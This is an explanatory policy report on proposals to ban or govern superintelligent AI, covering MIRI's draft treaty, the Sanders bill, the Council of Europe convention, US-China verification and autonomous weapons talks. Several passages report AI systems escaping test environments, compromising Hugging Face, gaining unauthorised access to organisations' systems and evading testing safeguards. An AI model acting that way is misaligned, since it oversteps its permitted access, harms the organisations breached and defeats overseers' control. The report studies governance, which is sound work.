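| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
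| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

A large data centre could be used to break the ban within a few hours, so occasional visits would not be enough. At the secret site imagined in Plan A, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents, breaking the ban would take about 34 minutes.

### Finding and watching the chips

Article V gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and place it in a declared facility. This conflicts with the authors' timetable, which allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. They think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty with those below 100.

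As in Plan A, investigators would trace chips through sales records. They would also study satellite images. A large data centre needs transmission lines like those that serve an aluminium smelter, so the authors suggest inspecting smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. The authors think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could reach the prohibited threshold in under three hours.

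Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras, while smaller clusters would move to shared facilities that their owners could use remotely. Operators would declare what each chip was doing, and the Technical Body could rerun some of the work to check. Training currently requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on connections too slow for training but fast enough to run models. Facilities that inspectors could not verify would have to switch off their chips.

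The draft focuses much less on what finished models do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgment is hard to maintain after METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI assistance. An agreement signed now would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive measures and might become impossible.

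### Limits on research and speech

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and the authors don't want governments to monitor home computers. Advances can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years' progress. Approaches other than deep learning might need little hardware from the start.

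Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research into better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. The Technical Body would decide which of this research is illegal and which may continue under monitoring. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the illegal research. Specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The version on the book's website also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

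Each state would need an agency to enforce these rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside companies. The paper estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The plan works best if important ideas come only from staff at the leading companies. It also barely addresses research done by AI systems, which officials could not monitor through interviews.

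The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment. A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so a court might protect a researcher's right to publish while the United States remained obliged under the treaty to prevent publication.

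Scher and colleagues call the research ban controversial and normally a bad idea, and defend it only because they think a lasting halt requires it. They would begin with funding and publication because they expect most researchers to want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That is plausible for employees of large companies, but the approach offers less protection against a small group working in private.

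### Breaches and states that refuse to join

A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The consensus rule, read literally, would also let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

Holdouts matter because a halt among only the leading countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join under American and Chinese influence, partly for access to chips.

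States that refused to join could not normally buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, though the paper suggests closing that route if necessary. Article I also allows only members to own potentially dangerous chips. That rule would not bind non-members, so in practice members would depend on supply controls and threats.

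Article XII sets out how members would enforce the ban. They would ordinarily begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities. That member would have to keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

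The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. States disagree about whether the article permits pre-emptive force at all, and bombing a data centre because of what its owner might train there would require a very broad reading of it. The paper cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents. These show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that the targets will accept it. A state outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating, and it might have nuclear weapons.

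### What the draft takes from nuclear treaties

The draft agreement's preamble and Article I are modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as is its bargain, in which states accept inspection and keep the peaceful benefits of a dangerous technology. Its monitoring is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, oversees over 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. The nuclear regime also has a precedent for Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

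The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker on enforcement. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people still consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states lower. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard even one violation that produced a superintelligence would be unacceptable.

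Superintelligence also has no equivalent of plutonium, because the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling by about two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. IAEA inspectors can use physics to determine how much missing material is dangerous, but the Technical Body would have to keep revising its estimate of how much compute is dangerous.

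The institutions differ too. The IAEA is an international agency with a board of 35 states. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs in person, and the Technical Body would have to pass everything it learns to both governments, including, for example, what a German company declares about its data centre.

Leaving would also be harder. The draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If the United States left while the Council had only two members, China alone would decide whether these arrangements were acceptable. An American president would probably not comply, and the authors admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

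### The 2023 compute cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed a simpler ban two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also puts the upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but regulation would begin at 10²¹, a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold.

Miotti's treaty prohibited possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, an OpenAI model already in use in 2023. MIRI's draft lets people keep such models, which makes it easier to accept but leaves capable systems in use.

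The earlier text did not ban research. Miotti expected algorithms to improve and relied on states to lower the cap at annual conferences in Geneva. States would report their own hardware and negotiate an inspection agency later. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries had ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could have brought it into force. MIRI's fifteen articles have no rule on ratification or entry into force, which is one of the hardest points to negotiate.

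### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers to strengthen authoritarian rule.

They respond to this last concern by arguing that racing would be worse, because if someone did build a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This complements their main argument, that nobody would control it. Someone who expects neither result, because superintelligence is far off, would see the surveillance as a harm with little benefit. The forecasts from late 2026 make that position harder to defend than it was when they wrote the draft.

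Other critics think AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Plan A depends on a cautious version of this idea. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to try. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They argue for a halt of decades because it is uncertain how hard alignment is, and they note that leaders could end a long halt early.

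Some would go further than MIRI and destroy the chips. A government that abandoned the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, giving others time to intervene. Under the draft, it would have working data centres immediately. MIRI keeps the chips because people benefit from existing AI and because it believes monitoring can work. Keeping them is the weakest of the draft's compromises, given how quickly a large data centre could pass the threshold.

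In November 2025 they judged the plan sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new AI development methods could undermine it. They noted that models were already improving by using more compute while answering, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

### Support and resistance in 2026

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, he argued that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. He thinks the resources needed to build it could become too small to monitor within a few years. He also noted that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But superintelligence may be dangerous as soon as it exists, so the number of states that acquired the bomb is a better and less comforting comparison.

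According to Miotti, more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, up to a ban. In the United States, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, supported the call for a prohibition in autumn 2025. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for another warning.

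Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), his office cited several escapes by AI systems. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In others, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

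The bill, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is much broader than MIRI's and might already cover the leading models of late 2026. If it does, the department would have to supervise their destruction.

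The bill also makes it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Until such an agreement existed, the United States would pause alone, which MIRI estimates would gain about six months.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that his administration preferred a voluntary process, created in June, for companies to share models with the government before release.

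MIRI suggests that governments work toward its draft agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint pledge not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They could test inspection methods together before agreeing on limits. Each stage would build trust for the next, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling until the research limits took effect in the last stage.

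## The Council of Europe convention and the 2026 call for a UN institution

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding AI treaty negotiated by governments. The treaty mostly obliges states to keep AI within human rights standards they already accept, which is far less than MIRI's fifteen articles demand. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries asked for something stronger, an international institution that could help check what AI developers do, but nobody has drafted a text for it.

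### What the convention obliges states to do

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law took two years to negotiate. The Council of Europe's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September in Vilnius.

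A state that joins must protect its elections and democratic institutions from AI that would undermine them. It must ensure that people can identify AI-generated content where the risks call for it, and give anyone whose rights an AI system has violated a way to seek a remedy. It must also require risk assessments of AI systems, with measures that match how severe and likely the harm is. Under Article 16, each state must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but can decide for itself whether to impose one.

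These are aims more than rules. If a welfare office used an AI system to flag fraud, for example, the state would have to make sure that claimants could learn enough about the system to contest a decision. The convention sets no maximum error rate, standard test or fine, and no limit on any model's compute or capabilities.

### Companies, armies and laboratories

Article 3 sets looser rules for private companies than for governments. Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the convention's principles. For all other companies, a state must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU attached a declaration on private companies when it ratified, and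 it can meet the duty largely through its AI Act.

The choice was a compromise between the United States, which wanted the rules for companies to be optional, and the EU, which wanted them to apply across the board. As a result, one party could subject a chatbot company to all the obligations while another relied on guidance and existing consumer law, and both could say they were complying.

The convention also has three exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

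The research exemption matters most for advanced AI, because the dangers that Plan A and MIRI's draft address begin inside the laboratory. The OpenAI test that led to the breach at Hugging Face affected outsiders, so a party to the convention could probably have treated it as covered. A model that stayed inside the company while it automated the design of its successor would be much harder to bring under the convention. If a defence ministry ran the project, the convention would not apply.

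### The oversight body and the missing ratifications

A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, would oversee the convention. Each state would report to it within two years of joining and regularly afterwards, and would need at least one effective domestic oversight mechanism. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes the conference as a forum, not a court. It could interpret the text, follow how states apply it and gradually settle what they expect of one another, but it could not punish anyone. States would negotiate their disputes, and any of them could leave on about three months' notice.

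None of this had started by December 2026, because the convention was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101 (Newsbeast, *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In late September, Portfolio reported that the EU was still the only party to have ratified. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification, so even if four more states had ratified before the end of September, it could not have entered into force until 1 January 2027.

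The remaining four ratifications may be slow to come. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 members, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU as a party in its own right, so the three Council of Europe members required will probably have to come from outside the Union. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine have signed. A minister can sign the convention, but ratifying it may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules.

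Portfolio draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty as soon as they sign, but they face reporting and scrutiny only once they ratify. Jimoh thinks signing still matters, because a signatory must refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. But the treaty's duties are so general that it is hard to think of an ordinary AI policy that would defeat it.

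### A general treaty first, protocols later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out aims and principles, establishes regular meetings, and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. A state can join the convention without joining every protocol. The best-known examples are environmental. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to protect the ozone layer without requiring them to cut any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set the cuts. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

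Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed the same design for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Governments would first agree to work together on three problems: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing cross-border risks, and making effective and legitimate global decisions about AI. Protocols with specific commitments would follow. This would let states begin before they agree on the hard parts. A protocol on dangerous training runs, for example, might start with the few countries that have leading developers, while the rest stayed in the wider convention and kept some influence over it.

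The Council of Europe's treaty is a framework in a looser sense, because it leaves the details mainly to each state's domestic law and sets no timetable for protocols. The Council has since published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights.

How long it takes to get from a framework convention to a protocol in force depends on how much the protocol costs to carry out. The Montreal Protocol entered into force less than four years after states adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force almost thirteen years after the adoption of the climate convention. If governments adopted an AI framework at the end of 2027, its first protocol would enter into force in autumn 2031 on the ozone timetable and in autumn 2040 on the climate timetable.

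A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, just as a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This similarity is helpful because the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. But chemical manufacturers were already developing substitutes they could sell, and no AI developer has a substitute for a more capable model. Timing is a bigger problem, because both timetables would probably start too late if the forecast from Lifland and colleagues is right.

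### What the leaders asked for in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some newspapers counted 22 countries. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

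The leaders cite AI systems that have evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
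3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The wording is cautious. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing, but a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors, so this would require a law. They ask UN members only to "explore" the institution. Once a model crossed a threshold, states would meet, but the statement doesn't say that anyone would have to stop. Unlike MIRI's draft, it doesn't name the thresholds or ask for a slowdown.

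Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN system, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. He left the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN, an apparent reference to President Trump. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 under Britain's presidency would take up the idea.

The International Atomic Energy Agency would be a demanding model for an AI agency. It relies on safeguards agreements that states have accepted, and its board can report violations to the Security Council. An AI agency with the same procedure could refer a violation by Kenya with some hope of a response, but the United States and China could veto any action against themselves.

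Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was pleased that leaders had spoken up but added that the urgency of the situation called for practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

### Why the absent countries matter

The United States, China, India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France did not sign, as Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reported. Without the United States and China, the signatories can set standards but can't send evaluators into most of the companies whose models worry them. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to American law, and DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law.

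India has no AI developer on the scale of the leading American companies, but it has the world's largest population and considerable influence among developing countries, which the leaders say they want to include. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let five states keep their weapons and denied them to everyone else. An AI institution that froze capabilities at a threshold only American and Chinese companies had crossed would be open to the same complaint.

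The signatories have some power of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the European Commission enforces the EU's AI rules in a very large market. But using the supply of those machines to force Washington into an agreement would be an extraordinary step for a group made up mostly of American allies, and none of them proposed it.

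On 9 November, the Élysée, the French president's office, published the French-led *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which both governments and companies signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

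American companies made commitments under the Paris Call even though their government had not signed. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. A company could therefore withdraw its commitment as soon as keeping it became expensive.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Trump answered the September statement the next day. He told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence." His position follows from his claim that week that whoever wins AI wins, since on that view any rule that slows the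 leader helps China.

The administration rejected control of AI by anyone else, but Trump did not rule out every form of control. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported that he had earlier said the Justice Department would monitor AI if necessary, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to retain the ability to intervene.

China's language is much closer to that of the September statement. At the White House two days after Trump's speech, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. In July, he had called for international cooperation and said that no single country should dominate AI. China also argues that safety shouldn't become a pretext for technological barriers such as American limits on chip sales. That objection would apply to an institution that verified compliance by restricting chips, which may be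 one reason China didn't sign. Trump claimed before the summit that Beijing, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

Some Chinese scholars want proof of safety as well as principles. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University cites tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. China and the United States would both have to provide proof, however, and Trump said after the summit that he did not want to open American AI to a rival at least a year behind.

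At the summit, the United States and China did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that the channel is not arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

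It may not work well even as a telephone line. In February 2023, Chinese officials declined to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An AI system attacking a military network could leave either government only minutes to respond.

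António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the two countries to follow the example of American and Soviet leaders, who recognised that they had to manage a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons nine years later, in 1972. Nine years from September 2026 would be 2035, well after Plan A needs the two governments to be inspecting each other's data centres.

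### Rival designs

Four other proposals compete with the institution Stubb and Støre want. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. Chinese and Western researchers have worked on ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the University of Oxford AI governance researcher Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries, modelled partly on financial regulation.

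| Design | Who would join | What would bind them | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, the EU and other states that sign or accede | The treaty, through each state's own laws | Scrutiny by the other parties, then negotiation |
| Institution in the September statement | UN members | Undecided | Undecided |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Any state, with an emphasis on developing countries | Shared standards that allow for national differences | No penalty in the 2025 proposal |
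| Manchester Compact | G20 members first | A political commitment | Damage to reputation |
| US-China verification | The United States and China | Whatever commitments the two make | The other side finds out and chooses its response |
| Trager's certification body | States whose regulation passes review | Domestic law that meets common standards | Loss of certification, and possibly of markets and chips |

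China's proposed organisation would appeal most to governments that care more about getting AI than about restraining it. Its stated purposes include narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries and aligning technical rules. Western proposals tend to neglect the first of these and focus on protecting poorer countries from models those countries can't yet afford. China's organisation would do little about a dangerous training run in China, because it would leave each government's policy in place.

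Burnham's compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has a great advantage over the September list because the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its communiqués, so any text would have to satisfy a president who had just rejected global control of AI. Agreement is most likely on the least demanding parts, such as reporting incidents.

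### How the United States and China might check each other

Security experts in the United States and China have proposed narrower measures. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines around nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments don't use the phrase for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. They depend mainly on restraint and communication, so a state that suspected cheating would still need a way to check.

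Twelve researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum in November. The paper starts by turning a governance goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. "No company has trained a model above this many FLOP without an outside evaluation" is such a claim, but "AI stays under human control" is not one until the two countries define it.

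Shih and colleagues then set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits by inspectors would fit best under oversight. Proof might mean a cryptographic method that shows a computation ran as declared without revealing the model, and infrastructure might mean monitoring chips and data centres. A government worried about spies would have reason to prefer proof, because it could show compliance without letting the other side's officials into its laboratories. Shih and colleagues concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing, so neither government could adopt the whole set now.

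Unlike Plan A and MIRI's draft, this work does not specify what to verify, so it is useful for almost any deal, including a small one. But even perfect verification would achieve nothing if the two governments never agreed on a limit.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulators enforce them, rather than license individual companies. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. A government that let its developers violate the standards would therefore lose customers for its industry, without the need for a Security Council vote.

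The financial precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. It reviews countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat transactions with them as riskier. Kida and Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, all signatories of the September statement, were each listed, changed their rules and came off the list within about three years.

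The same record shows the limits of the method. In 2016, the task force found that the United States fell badly short on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Listing hurts a country when it needs the markets of the countries that drew up the list. An AI organisation with American backing could press almost every other country. Without that backing, it would be asking Europe and its partners to refuse American software that their own firms depend on. Trager's design works best on the countries least likely to build superintelligence first, although it could keep developers from moving to them.

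## The negotiations on human control of autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats have been trying to agree on how much control people must keep over weapons that choose their own targets, a narrower problem than the one the 20 leaders raised in September. No other attempt to write human control of machines into a treaty has lasted as long. In November 2026, the diplomats agreed to continue working until 2028.

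Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. These weapons don't necessarily use AI. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground decides when to fire. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

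### Twelve years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and campaigners want a new protocol for autonomous weapons. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts.

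At a review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but the conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch supports a treaty and co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one.

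In 2023 the parties agreed that the experts would write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The next review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules. Campaigners wanted a protocol within a year, and Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that on 21 November the parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

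Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", and it is one compared with 2021. The experts must now produce an instrument, whereas before they only had to discuss proposals. But the same states will decide whether it is binding, and any one of them can still refuse.

### What the General Assembly voted for

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution before the full Assembly does. Since 2023 the requests in the resolutions on autonomous weapons have grown more demanding, while support has stayed roughly level.

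| Date | Body | For–against–abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164–5–8 | A report on states' views |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166–3–15 | A meeting in New York, held in May 2025 |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156–5–8 | Completion of the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164–6–7 | The same |
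| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 in favour | Negotiation of an instrument |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against the resolution in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Russia had objected from the start that the General Assembly was undermining the Geneva group, as the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records. After the 2026 vote, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported support from more than four-fifths of UN members. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, cited the same vote three weeks later when it expressed regret at the outcome in Geneva.

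These resolutions are recommendations, and they can pass by a large majority without the support of the states that matter most. In December 2025 the Assembly also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, voted against it.

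### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since about 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition. In most versions, the person using a weapon must understand how it will behave, be able to limit what it attacks, where and for how long, and be able to stop it. A commander who sends a munition to search an empty stretch of desert for tanks for ten minutes can predict fairly well what it will do. The commander has far less control if the same munition searches a city for two days.

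The experts' September text avoids "meaningful". In den Bosch described its contents to a preparatory meeting that month, of which there is an automatic transcript, UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It contains:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that the laws of war apply to them;
- a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with those laws;
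- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The choice between "control" and "judgment" matters because control suggests that somebody can still affect the weapon during the attack. An engineer can exercise judgment when testing a weapon, and a commander when deciding to launch it, hours before it strikes. American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Russia accepts the word "control" but wants each state to choose its own methods. Italy's delegate said that under the agreed text people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. This flexibility allowed everyone to agree, but a commander who approves every strike and one who only launches the drone could both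 claim to meet the requirement.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Without that guidance, it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

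Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people, and restrict all others. France's delegate said the September report confirmed the two-tier structure.

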